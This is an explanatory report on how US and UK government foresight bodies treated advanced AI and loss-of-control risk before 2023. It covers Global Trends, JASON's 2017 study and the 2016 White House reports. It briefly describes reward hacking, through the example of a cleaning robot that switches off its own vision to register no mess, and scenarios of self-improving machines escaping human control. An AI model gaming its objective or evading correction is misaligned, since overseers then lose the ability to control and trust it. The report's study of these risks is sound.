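# Government foresight, horizon scanning and extreme-risk planning on transformative AI before 2023

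## How governments look ahead, and what they meant by advanced AI

Government foresight is how public bodies prepare for futures they cannot predict. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Futures and Foresight* (2009), a briefing for British legislators, traces it to the 1950s, when American military planners took it up with the RAND Corporation and French officials applied it to land use. Most industrialised countries now run such exercises, and artificial intelligence has become a regular subject. In March 2026, the US intelligence community called AI a "defining technology" of the century in its annual threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

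Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI had no settled place in government foresight. It appeared in intelligence forecasts, studies for parliaments, UN reports and occasionally disaster plans. These documents were written under different rules and often used the same words to mean different things.

### Four ways of looking ahead

Officials use the names of these activities loosely. Beat Habegger's *Horizon Scanning in Government* (2009), a study for the Swiss civil protection office, found that "horizon scanning" could mean either a single tool for gathering information or foresight as a whole. The table uses the narrower meanings.

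| Activity | Usual product | Time horizon | Main readers | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Short papers on emerging issues | Beyond the current parliament, sometimes 50 years or more | Policy staff in departments | None |
| Strategic foresight | Trend reports and scenarios | Often about two decades | Ministers and senior officials | Usually none; Finland is an exception |
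| Technology assessment | A study of one technology, with policy options | Depends on the question | Members of a legislature | None |
| National risk assessment | A scored list of possible emergencies | The next few years | Ministers and emergency planners | Strong in practice, since planners work from the list |

The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* defines horizon scanning as a systematic examination of information for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the parliamentary term. Scanners look for "weak signals", small or surprising developments that may turn out to be part of a pattern. They deliberately draw on varied sources because, as Habegger notes, specialists tend to confirm one another's opinions. A scan can therefore include ideas that hardly any officials believe. In 2006, for example, a British scan raised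 the possibility of human rights for robots. Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) explains that, after a 2013 review by Jon Day, ultimate responsibility for the UK's horizon scanning lay with the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. Despite this senior backing, nobody is required to respond to a scan.

*Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2021), a paper from the OECD and the Slovak environment ministry, describes how strategic foresight practitioners take the signs of change found by scanning, build several possible futures from them and ask how present policies would fare in each. The best-known American product is Global Trends, which the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior US intelligence analysts, has published every four years since 1997 for policymakers early in each administration. The 2021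 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, forecast that AI would benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040. An incoming US administration may ignore the report, but Finland's government must produce a "Report on the Future" in its second year in office, and a permanent parliamentary committee examines it and submits a response to the Parliament.

Technology assessment serves legislators, who need an account of a technology that does not come from the government or the firms selling it. The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) has 27 members from 11 committees. Prítyi and colleagues report that its stated role is to be an "honest broker" that sets out options and their likely effects on society. In 2018 STOA published a study titled *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, to which no institution was obliged to respond.

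National risk assessment has the most practical weight. Officials list the emergencies they judge plausible, score each one for likelihood and impact, and plan accordingly. In the UK the full list is the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and since 2008 the government has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 obliges emergency services and local councils to assess risks and keep plans ready. In the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, said the NSRA covered two digital dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation, and so missed how AI might affect every other risk on the list. Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk criticised the NSRA's design,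 saying it looked only at the immediate future, treated risks as events that arrive from outside, and paid very little attention to systemic risks.

### The robot-rights paper of 2006

The British paper *Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?* is the earliest of these documents. It said that if AI were achieved and came into wide use, or if robots became able to copy and upgrade their own kind, "calls may be made for human rights to be extended to robots". Citizens' duties, such as voting and paying taxes, might then balance those rights. Some of the press misreported the paper. InformationWeek's headline, *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans*, turned this conditional statement into an unconditional forecast.

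The management consultancy Outsights and the polling company Ipsos MORI wrote it for the government's Horizon Scanning Centre, which was set up in 2005. Science|Business' *UK government scans the science and technology horizons* (2007) counts 246 papers in the whole exercise: 100 in the Delta Scan, on science and technology, and 146 in the Sigma Scan, which covered all of public policy and included the work on robots. The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate* (2006) gives a total of 270. Richard O'Brien of Outsights said that the team started with authoritative evidence on existing trends and then added "alternative material", including journals, interviews with leading thinkers and blogs.

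Roboticist Alan Winfield's blog post *The Rights of Robot* (2007) gives details about the paper that the news stories left out. The paper was little more than 700 words long. It rated its scenario's likelihood at one star out of three and gave a timescale of 21 to 50 years or more. Winfield thought even that was too generous. He called the chance of robot rights within 20 to 50 years negligible because robots then had roughly the intelligence of insects.

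Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, stressed that the scans were independent and were not government policy. Stephen Beard (2006), in the radio report *Robots have rights too!*, likewise found the researchers careful to say that they were not predicting anything. They were following a supposition to see where it led. Their supposition, a machine that can improve itself, is also the starting point of most later arguments that people might lose control of AI. In the passages that journalists quoted, it leads instead to income support, housing, "robo-healthcare" and compulsory military service.

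The follow-up was modest. According to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's *What will the next 50 years bring in robotics research?* (2007), a network of roboticists used the paper as the starting point for a public debate in London in April 2007. The network's agenda included robot licensing and safety-critical testing. The Singaporean Civil Service College's *Mainstreaming the Praxis of Foresight* describes how the Horizon Scanning Centre kept using the Sigma Scan as material for case studies and workshops. The Health and Safety Executive used the wider exercise to support a funding bid in the next spending review.

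### Words for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks, while narrow AI does one kind of thing, such as filtering spam or recognising faces. AGI was the term for advanced AI that officials used most readily, though not always in the same sense. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used "General AI" to mean a notional future system whose behaviour appears at least as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks", as quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of such systems. The technology chapter of *Structural Forces*, in the National Intelligence Council's Global Trends 2040, defines AGI as a system that may "match or exceed"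 a human being's understanding and capacity to learn. A test could in principle settle whether a system meets the White House definition, which concerns observable behaviour, but understanding is harder to test for.

"Match or exceed" also blurs the distinction between AGI and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The distinction matters because employers and police forces already know, in some form, the problems posed by a machine equal to a capable person, but not those posed by a machine far beyond everyone. The White House report kept the two apart by using the phrase "super-intelligent General AI". The same sentence, quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016), advises that long-term concerns about such systems should have little effect on current policy.

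Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be as large as those of the industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns effects, a system could qualify without being general. Most of the official documents don't use the term, although the idea was in circulation. Global Trends 2040 lists AI among technologies with the potential for "transformative change", but it gives new materials and biotechnology equal prominence.

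Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Value alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, and success at it would remove the main cause of that danger. Officials tended to describe these two ideas without naming them. In the summary of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Executive Office of the President asked practitioners to keep AI systems "governable" and consistent with human values and aspirations. A companion federal research plan, released at the same time, did use the term "value-alignment". By the end of the period, the vocabulary had reached people inside the intelligence world. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), who worked at the US National Intelligence University, took up "the question of control", a phrase from the full title of their paper, *Examining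 the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. The paper includes a disclaimer that the views are theirs and not official policy.

### Three kinds of danger

The same documents often list different kinds of danger in one sentence. Misuse involves someone who intends harm, such as a criminal who automates fraud or a government that automates surveillance. An accident is harm that nobody intends. The White House report clearly describes the ordinary kind, in which a system that worked in the "closed world" of the laboratory meets something unforeseen outside it. Loss of control is the extreme case of an accident, because the usual remedy of switching the system off no longer works. Slow social disruption requires neither malice nor malfunction. AI systems do what their owners want, and many such uses together put people out of work or weaken their institutions.

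Global Trends 2040 warns that the spread of AI, particularly in warfare, raises the risk of "intentional misuse or unintended engagement or escalation". This covers both misuse and accidents, and the next paragraph moves on to employment. The remedies for these problems have little in common. Policing and export controls address misuse, testing and engineering address accidents, and schooling or taxation addresses the loss of work. A document can therefore discuss "AI risk" at length without mentioning loss of control, and an early warning about deepfakes or unemployment should not count as foresight of a catastrophe.

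Cave gave the Lords committee an analogy for gradual harms. A committee on the steam engine 200 years ago might have worried about exploding boilers and hands caught in the gears if it had looked only at the machine. It would have missed rapid urbanisation, the industrialisation of war and the rise of communism and fascism. Cave proposed starting from bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how AI makes each more likely. That approach would suit gradual harms well. It is less obvious that it would catch loss of control, which does not involve making a familiar emergency more likely.

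### What officials could have known, and when

AI advanced quickly while these documents were appearing. Deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple adjustable units on large amounts of data, took off in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto used it to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text fluently. The company released ChatGPT, a conversational system built on GPT-3's successors, on 30 November 2022.

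Official accounts of AI lagged behind the technology. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council published a chart of AI's trajectory, with examples ranging from aeroplane autopilots and antilock brakes to facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. The chart included no language model and listed the emergence and capability of AGI as "unclear". In January of that year, the journalist John Thornhill had told the Lords committee that he had played with GPT-3 and found it "quite phenomenal". His concern about it was disinformation.

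Catastrophic scenarios were easier to find than technical signals. *Superintelligence* (2014), a widely sold book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued that a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that they might not get a second chance to correct it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, which leading AI scientists signed. A second letter that July called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By 2016 these arguments were reaching government through ordinary channels. When the White House science office asked the public for information on AI, MIRI sent a submission, and it later called the resulting report "very promising". After 2015, people who left catastrophe out of their writing about AI for governments could easily have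 found the argument for including it.

### Four questions for every document

Documents this different can still be compared on the same points: what their writers said about advanced AI, how they reached it, what authority they had, and what governments did next. Exact wording comes first because, as with the robots, a "may" easily becomes a "will" in the retelling. Method matters because, as the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology warned in 2009, expert-driven work can produce images of the future that look incontestable and play down the assumptions behind them. Authority is easy to overrate. Global Trends comes from the top of the US intelligence system, but its disclaimer, reproduced in Value Match's *CIA Global Trends A More Contested World 2040*, presents it as the council's own perspective, not as the coordinated view of the intelligence community or as US policy.

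British experience shows that foresight can change policy. A 2004 foresight project on flooding shaped the government's flood strategy, and a 2007 project on obesity led to a cross-government strategy the following year. But the parliamentary office found that there was often no mechanism for connecting foresight to policy, and no systematic and open evaluation of whether futures work had met its aims. Estonia has since introduced some evaluation of this kind. Prítyi and colleagues report that its parliament's Foresight Centre goes back to its old scenarios after a set period and compares them with what happened.

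## Intelligence and defence trend reports, 2008 to 2021

Like Estonia, the US National Intelligence Council has reviewed its old forecasts. It began work on *Global Trends 2040* (2021) by evaluating earlier editions of the four-yearly report, the first of which was published in November 1997 and looked ahead to 2010. ODNI (2008), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, to which the council belongs, said the series aimed to prompt public discussion of how to respond to geopolitical trends. Between 2008 and 2021 AI went from a marginal topic in the series to one with its own section. In 2021 the council named "runaway AI" as a possible existential threat, but only in a single sentence, and none of its scenarios explored the idea.

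### How the council wrote Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group built the 2021 edition of *Global Trends* in three stages, according to its foreword. The group started with four "structural forces": demographics, the environment, economics and technology. It chose these partly because the available data supported projections with reasonable confidence. Next it considered how societies, governments and the international system might respond, which is harder to predict because it depends on people's choices. Finally it identified a few key uncertainties and used them to create five scenarios for 2040.

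Treating technology as a structural force works for things that follow an existing curve, such as the number of devices connected to the internet, but nobody could extrapolate the arrival of AGI from a data series the way demographers project Japan's median age.

The National Intelligence Council thanked the State Department's intelligence bureau for hosting dozens of workshops, and RAND, Oxford Economics and others for commissioned studies. The group also spoke to high-school students in Washington and civil society organisations in Africa. Jason Matheny, a former head of the intelligence community's research agency, was among the experts who contributed to early drafts or reviewed them. He had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. The council did not record who commented on which passage, so any link between Matheny and the sentence on runaway AI is a guess.

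According to Gale (2021), in *The NIC's Global Trends 2040 Report*, Avril Haines, the new director of national intelligence, reviewed the finished 2021 edition before it went to President Biden and Congress. She also presented it to the public in an online event at USIP, a federally funded peace institute. The council's analysts do not advocate policies, so a president who found an alarming forecast in the report would not find a recommendation for responding to it.

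### AI in the editions of 2008, 2012 and 2017

*Global Trends 2025*, published in November 2008, four years before deep learning's breakthrough, contained little about AI. Its examples of drivers, quoted in beSpacific's *National Intelligence Council Report*, were globalisation, population change, emerging powers, weakening international institutions, a warming climate and the politics of energy supply. A preparatory study, sponsored by the National Intelligence Council (2008) and published that April, came closer to the subject. In it, the consultancy SRI Consulting Business Intelligence identified six potentially disruptive technologies, including service robotics and the Internet of Things.

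The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) separated "megatrends", which the council thought nearly certain, from "game-changers", which could alter the course of events. The Claremont Review of Books counted six game-changers, including technological breakthroughs, along with four alternative worlds and several "black swans", or sudden disruptive events. The black swans included a severe pandemic, a collapse of the euro and a solar storm, but no AI accident. The report came out in December 2012, a couple of months after the Toronto team won its image-recognition contest.

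By January 2017, when the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress*, the summary named AI as a threat to jobs. The report warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust, displacing workers and closing off the usual route by which poor countries develop. It also expected attackers to use robotic systems and cyber weapons against infrastructure from a distance. The first risk is slow disruption and the second is misuse, and neither involves a system that its operators cannot stop.

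ASIS International's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust* notes that the same edition warned of a global pandemic. In 2021, after COVID-19 had killed more than 2.5 million people, the National Intelligence Council conceded that it had imagined pandemics in earlier editions but "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive one could be. A danger's inclusion in Global Trends evidently did not mean that it was well understood, let alone prepared for.

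### What Global Trends 2040 forecast for AI

The council's most confident forecast in 2021 was that AI would benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040. It based this on better health care, safer transport, personalised education, improved software and higher crop yields, all fairly ordinary applications that narrow AI could deliver. The council gave no date for AGI, although the time axis of its chart ran to 2060.

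The National Intelligence Council expected AI to transform almost all industries, creating some kinds of work and eliminating others. People would commonly work in teams with machines, and countries and companies would need to retrain their workers. In the economics chapter, it cited a study that estimated a possible gain of 1.2 per cent of global GDP a year if 70 per cent of companies adopted some form of AI by 2030.

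The council repeatedly discussed surveillance. It thought authoritarian governments would probably use the growing supply of data to monitor and even control their populations, and it foresaw "smart cities" in which cameras and other sensors, combined with AI, track people and vehicles. In the section on terrorism, it said that a single attacker with AI-guided vehicles might strike dozens of targets in one incident, but that governments would have better tools for identifying plotters.

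Great-power rivalry is a theme from the economics chapter through to the scenarios. The council expected countries that invested early to be the technology leaders of 2040, and thought some might restrict trade in the hope of being first. It also expected armed forces that adopted AI to gain strong advantages. It doubted that states could easily agree on limits, because they define AI differently, it has commercial as well as military uses, and private, often international, firms develop it. It suggested that rules might come later if crises were to "showcase the big risks and costs" of unrestrained arms development.

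The report's section on AI came closest to the alignment problem in a remark about opacity. It said that bias, unexpected outcomes and deliberate misdirection become more likely because people cannot easily see how AI systems reach decisions. The report proposed cooperation on transparent, trustworthy AI, which would help with a biased lending system, but it did not consider a system capable enough to resist correction.

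### The paragraph on existential threats

The council mentioned runaway AI elsewhere, in a paragraph of fewer than 100 words towards the end of the technology chapter. It wrote that technological advances may increase the number of existential threats, which it described as threats that could damage life on a global scale. Philosophers use a stricter definition, which requires extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The council's examples were "runaway AI", engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It called these risks "anthropomorphic", apparently meaning "anthropogenic", or caused by people.

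The authors did not explain what runaway AI is, how it might arise or how it relates to the AGI on their chart. They described all four examples as low-probability, high-impact events that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for. Even so, they thought that identifying such risks and planning for them in advance could provide some resilience to "exogenous shocks".

It is still notable that senior intelligence analysts publicly put runaway AI beside nuclear war and favoured preparing for it. But they also discussed nuclear weapons separately, giving reasons why their spread and possible use were becoming more likely, whereas they only mentioned runaway AI. "Exogenous" is also an odd word for a technology that companies in the council's own country were building. It suggests an emergency that arrives from outside, the same assumption that Simon Beard criticised in the UK's national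 risk assessment.

### The five scenarios

Three questions shaped the scenarios: how severe global challenges become, how states and others engage with the world, and what states prioritise. The table summarises each scenario and AI's role in it.

| Scenario | Main cause of change | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Research cooperation after the pandemic leads to an economic boom | One of the technologies behind the boom; the US and its allies lead in it by the mid-2030s |
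| A World Adrift | Debt, ageing populations, climate events and political deadlock | None named; technology "fails to provide solutions" |
| Competitive Coexistence | The US and China restore trade but keep competing | None named; neglected climate change is the long-term danger |
| Separate Silos | States raise barriers against trade, migrants and foreign data | Helps some states to make their economic blocs viable |
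| Tragedy and Mobilization | Failing fisheries and harvests cause a global famine | None named |

AI does not cause the catastrophe in any of the scenarios, and where it appears at all, it helps. The scenarios do include other technology going wrong and extreme events. In Separate Silos, some states experiment with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, with "disastrous consequences". In Tragedy and Mobilization, rumours of bread shortages lead to three days of violence in Philadelphia in which thousands die. That scenario also uses the phrase "existential threat", but to refer to the environmental crisis.

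The omission is probably due in part to the method. None of the three questions was about how capable AI would become, so the scenarios did not differ on this. A policymaker could use them to test a trade policy or an alliance, but not to work out what the government would do if AGI arrived in 2035. Five scenarios cannot cover everything, and the council presented them as illustrations of a wide range of possibilities. But it did include a worldwide famine in the early 2030s, which is also unlikely.

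Early commentary followed the report's emphasis. *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures* (2021), a column from the Council on Foreign Relations, described a forecast of disorder and competition between Washington and Beijing. In *A Resurgence of Democracy in 2040?*, Aftergood (2021) discussed AI as a source of national advantage. In the optimistic scenario, leading scientists flee China and Russia for the West, but Aftergood noted that US immigration rules made it hard for foreign AI specialists to stay. Aftergood also questioned the assumption that open societies innovate better, citing a study of Russia's inventive military robotics.

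### The British counterpart

The UK Ministry of Defence has its own series, Global Strategic Trends, written by its Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre as background for defence planning. The 2010, 2014 and 2018 editions covered the period to 2040, 2045 and 2050 respectively. The centre was in direct contact with the US National Intelligence Council, which listed it among the foresight partners consulted for the council's 2021 report.

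The 2014 British report forecast that robots would be as common by 2045 as computers were in 2014, and that some countries might replace large numbers of soldiers with them. It expected western countries to keep military decisions in human hands, at least for ethical reasons. That is a forecast of what governments would choose, and an ethical preference would not determine whether people could keep control of machines much more capable than themselves.

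### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

JASON, a panel of independent scientists, many of them physicists, has advised the US government on defence and technology since about 1960. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), published four years before the council named runaway AI, the panel wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed "existential threats" from AI "seem at best uninformed".

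The Pentagon's research and engineering office had commissioned the study. It wrote in its statement of work that existing robots coped badly with unfamiliar surroundings, so "we must develop the science base" for AGI. The office asked JASON four questions. The first was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for a machine to acquire knowledge in a general way, and the panel answered, "Generally speaking, no." The second was whether they could now build elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in open settings. JASON pointed to self-driving cars, but said this progress did not come from general intelligence. The third was whether researchers understood human social thinking well enough to build machines that users would trust. JASON said they did not, although it saw potential in systems that represent a user's goals. In the fourth, the office cited the 2015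 open letter on AI and asked whether people could verify that such systems do what is wanted. JASON replied that methods for doing so were "at present, immature".

The panel had several reasons for discounting the fears. AGI was a small field, and JASON thought it was famous for its ambition rather than its few results. The techniques behind the AI boom advanced one task at a time, and the panel expected them to affect AGI only modestly. Its example was Go. In 1997 the *New York Times* had predicted that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining neural networks with reinforcement learning and a massive search through possible moves, and JASON saw no breakthrough in general cognition.

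JASON also thought the word "autonomous" misled the public. For example, a South Korean robot sentry asks strangers for a password and can shoot them, but it follows rules, however complex, and does not set its own goals. The panel quoted the 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, in which prominent researchers said that no machine had self-sustaining long-term goals and that none was likely to in the near future.

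This was a fair description of AI in 2016. The best systems could recognise images, transcribe speech or play particular games, but none could apply its skill across the full range of human work. JASON's task was also limited to advising on basic research. It recommended a "modest" AGI portfolio and significant support for AI that augments human performance, which it considered much more promising. Three months earlier, the White House had likewise played down General AI as a present concern, though MIRI noted that it also recommended research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed".

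### Replies to JASON

JASON used evidence about existing AI to criticise people who were talking about future AI. The panel itself quoted Stephen Hawking, who had called the primitive forms of AI then in existence "very useful" and warned only about "full artificial intelligence". JASON's evidence showed that nobody had built such a system in 2016, but not that one would be safe.

The appeal to "most computer scientists" was also weak, because JASON cited no survey. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers that year, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Most of these researchers therefore expected things to turn out well, but they did not treat the danger as a misunderstanding.

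JASON's own technical chapters contain some of the best material for a reply. The panel described an experiment in which a neural network identified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After the experimenters added a faint pattern that looks like random noise to people, the network identified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. JASON concluded that such networks would always misclassify some inputs, and that the armed forces probably could not tolerate such mistakes. It also explained reinforcement learning, in which programmers give a computer a score to maximise and leave it to work out how. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* requires only a very capable machine with a badly chosen objective of this kind, not a human-like will. JASON treated unreliability as an engineering problem and AGI as a remote prospect, and did not consider what would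 happen if AGI arrived before the unreliability was fixed.

The panel was less certain than its most quotable sentence suggests. It saw "no clear, bright line" between the abilities of existing systems and those that seemed to need general intelligence. In one of its examples, a street scene with an accordion player, no computer could yet discuss whether a passer-by was going to leave a tip, but JASON thought a large enough dataset on human activities might change that. It also recalled that neural networks had long been a backwater before they became the field's most exciting subject, which is a reason not to draw confidence from the small size of AGI research.

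As well as sceptics, JASON had heard from Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known computer scientists to take loss of control seriously. He gave the last briefing it listed, on "Prospects for General Intelligence". The panel stated that its briefers were not responsible for its conclusions.

Later in 2017, Duettmann (2017) suggested in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a policy meeting, that examining high-risk scenarios was more instructive than investigating exact timelines further. The report concentrated on cybersecurity, near-term concerns and cooperation in the run-up to AGI. Planners can prepare for a scenario without first agreeing on when it will happen, so this approach avoids the dispute over dates, although Duettmann was not responding to JASON.

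### The readers, and the end of the American series

No recipient of these reports had to act on them. When JASON's study came out, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017) drew attention to AI's part in the Pentagon's plan for an advantage over rival powers. Global Trends had a broader readership, from Congress to the development professionals for whom Gale wrote. Gale found the 2021 launch "much more muted" than the one planned for an earlier edition at the South by Southwest festival in Austin.

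There was no 2025 edition. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a "partisan political agenda". It also says that Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and found that it broke professional standards of analysis and ran counter to the president's national security priorities. Outsiders cannot judge the claim about professional standards because ODNI did not publish the draft. Conflict with the president's priorities is a strange objection to a forecast, which is useful partly because it may contradict current priorities.

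Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* says that former officials gave the *New York Times* a different explanation. They said the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever pursued a political agenda. Neither side's account mentions AI.

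The council itself survived, and ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) confirms that it worked with the rest of the intelligence community on that year's assessment. The assessment has a separate heading for AI but deals mainly with threats over the next year, whereas Global Trends looked two decades ahead. The council's other work has suffered too. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that the CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025. An intelligence official told them that the CIA had resumed work on some of these assessments since Gabbard resigned in June 2026.

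According to Straight Arrow News, intelligence staff work on each edition of Global Trends for months under the outgoing administration, so reviving the series for the president who takes office in January 2029 would require a new team well before then.

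## The 2016 White House reports on AI

In October 2016, three months before Barack Obama left office, the White House published two documents on AI. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy report, concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. The companion research plan called for work on controlling machines that rewrite their own software. These positions are compatible only if somebody does the research and the government notices when AI advances faster than expected.

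### How officials wrote them

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, led the public side of the work. A new subcommittee on machine learning and AI drafted the policy report. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, had chartered the subcommittee in May 2016. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency.

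According to the Executive Office of the President, more than 2,000 people attended the five public workshops that OSTP co-hosted between May and July. The workshops covered law and governance, social good, emerging technology, safety and control, and economic effects. OSTP also asked the public for comments and received 161 responses, including the one from MIRI. Most commenters thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that point.

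Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Experts there said that doubts about safety were among the main obstacles to using AI in the real world. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the speakers. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from the same month about how a cleaning robot could go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. It might throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every item. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or bring habits from a factory floor into an office where they are dangerous.

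Officials reproduced the whole list in the policy report as evidence that a machine could be superhuman at detecting dirt and still lack common sense. In that chapter they did not connect the robot that blinds itself with the much larger fear of machines escaping human control, although in both cases a system pursues the goal its designers wrote down instead of the one they meant.

Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, then head of the intelligence community's research agency, co-chaired the separate task force that wrote the research plan. Matheny later contributed to Global Trends 2040. The task force drafted the plan between June and September, according to slides from the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), which represents American computing researchers, noted that the plan received less press than the policy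 report.

### The argument about General AI

The policy report spends about a page on General AI, the officials' term for AGI. It says that a "broad chasm" separates existing systems from general intelligence, and that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little headway. The council's Committee on Technology therefore agreed with what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that General AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, OSTP's director, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

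Elsewhere, the report cites less settled evidence. A footnote gives expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. A later chapter cites a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought General AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Those respondents could agree with Holdren and Smith only if they put nearly all of that probability in the last four years before 2040.

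Officials had good reasons to distrust such surveys. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most placed General AI about 20 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Another review found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. But this poor record is also a reason to doubt confident forecasts that something will not happen.

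*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* then describes a feared scenario in which a sufficiently intelligent machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are far ahead of humans. If such machines controlled critical systems, people might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The report places this scenario in the tradition of science fiction but acknowledges that some industry leaders share the fear. It also presents a more hopeful view, which it attributes to many researchers, of machines as assistants and teammates. It expresses doubt that the explosive growth would happen, since machine intelligence might keep improving gradually even after surpassing ours.

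*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not fears of superintelligent AI were justified. It did not claim that the fears were unfounded. The best preparation, it argued, was to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. Prudence required "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, but this concern should not be the main driver of policy.

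### Who would watch for milestones

Putting off special measures is much safer if someone is monitoring progress toward General AI. At the workshops, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI was approaching. Some researchers expected narrow systems to broaden gradually, and the report gave the example of a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person as one milestone on that path. Others would look for a single method that could do work that had previously required several. Others named specific technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one task to another. For instance, a program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

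These were useful signs to look for. In 2020, GPT-3 could translate, write verse and answer questions using one method, which anyone tracking the signs could have reported.

The table compares the three recommendations on monitoring with another from the same report, on jobs.

| Recommendation | Who was to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI, especially milestones, and report regularly to senior officials | The subcommittee on machine learning and AI | None |
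| Monitor AI in other countries | "The Government" | None |
| Tell the government about progress, including milestones that may be close | Industry | None |
| Investigate the effects of automation on jobs | The Executive Office of the President | End of 2016 |

On paper, the subcommittee was therefore responsible for monitoring milestones. It was to report to senior officials but only had to "consider" informing the public. Nobody in particular was responsible for watching other countries, and companies could ignore the request for information. That last weakness was serious because the authors themselves warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive.

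The White House delivered the jobs report on time, in December 2016. In it, officials called for "aggressive policy action" to help Americans disadvantaged by automation. The economic question had officials responsible for it, a deadline and a political constituency. Together, these tend to produce a report, though they don't guarantee good policy.

### The safety strategy in the research plan

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) has seven strategies, on subjects such as datasets, standards and the workforce. The first, on long-term investment, includes pursuing general AI. The task force wrote that most researchers thought general AI was decades away and that reaching it would take a sustained effort. "Long-term research" in these documents therefore usually means basic research that may pay off in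 decades, and a larger budget for it need not include any money for safety.

Safety is the subject of the fourth strategy. The task force called the lack of methods for ensuring safe and predictable performance a "critical gap" in AI. It gave four reasons why the problem is hard:

- AI systems work in surroundings too complicated for anyone to test every situation in advance.
- A system that keeps learning after its release may change in ways that are difficult to predict.
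- Programmers may fail to translate what they want into instructions, so that the system has the wrong goal.
- People respond to the same system differently, which affects how safely it performs.

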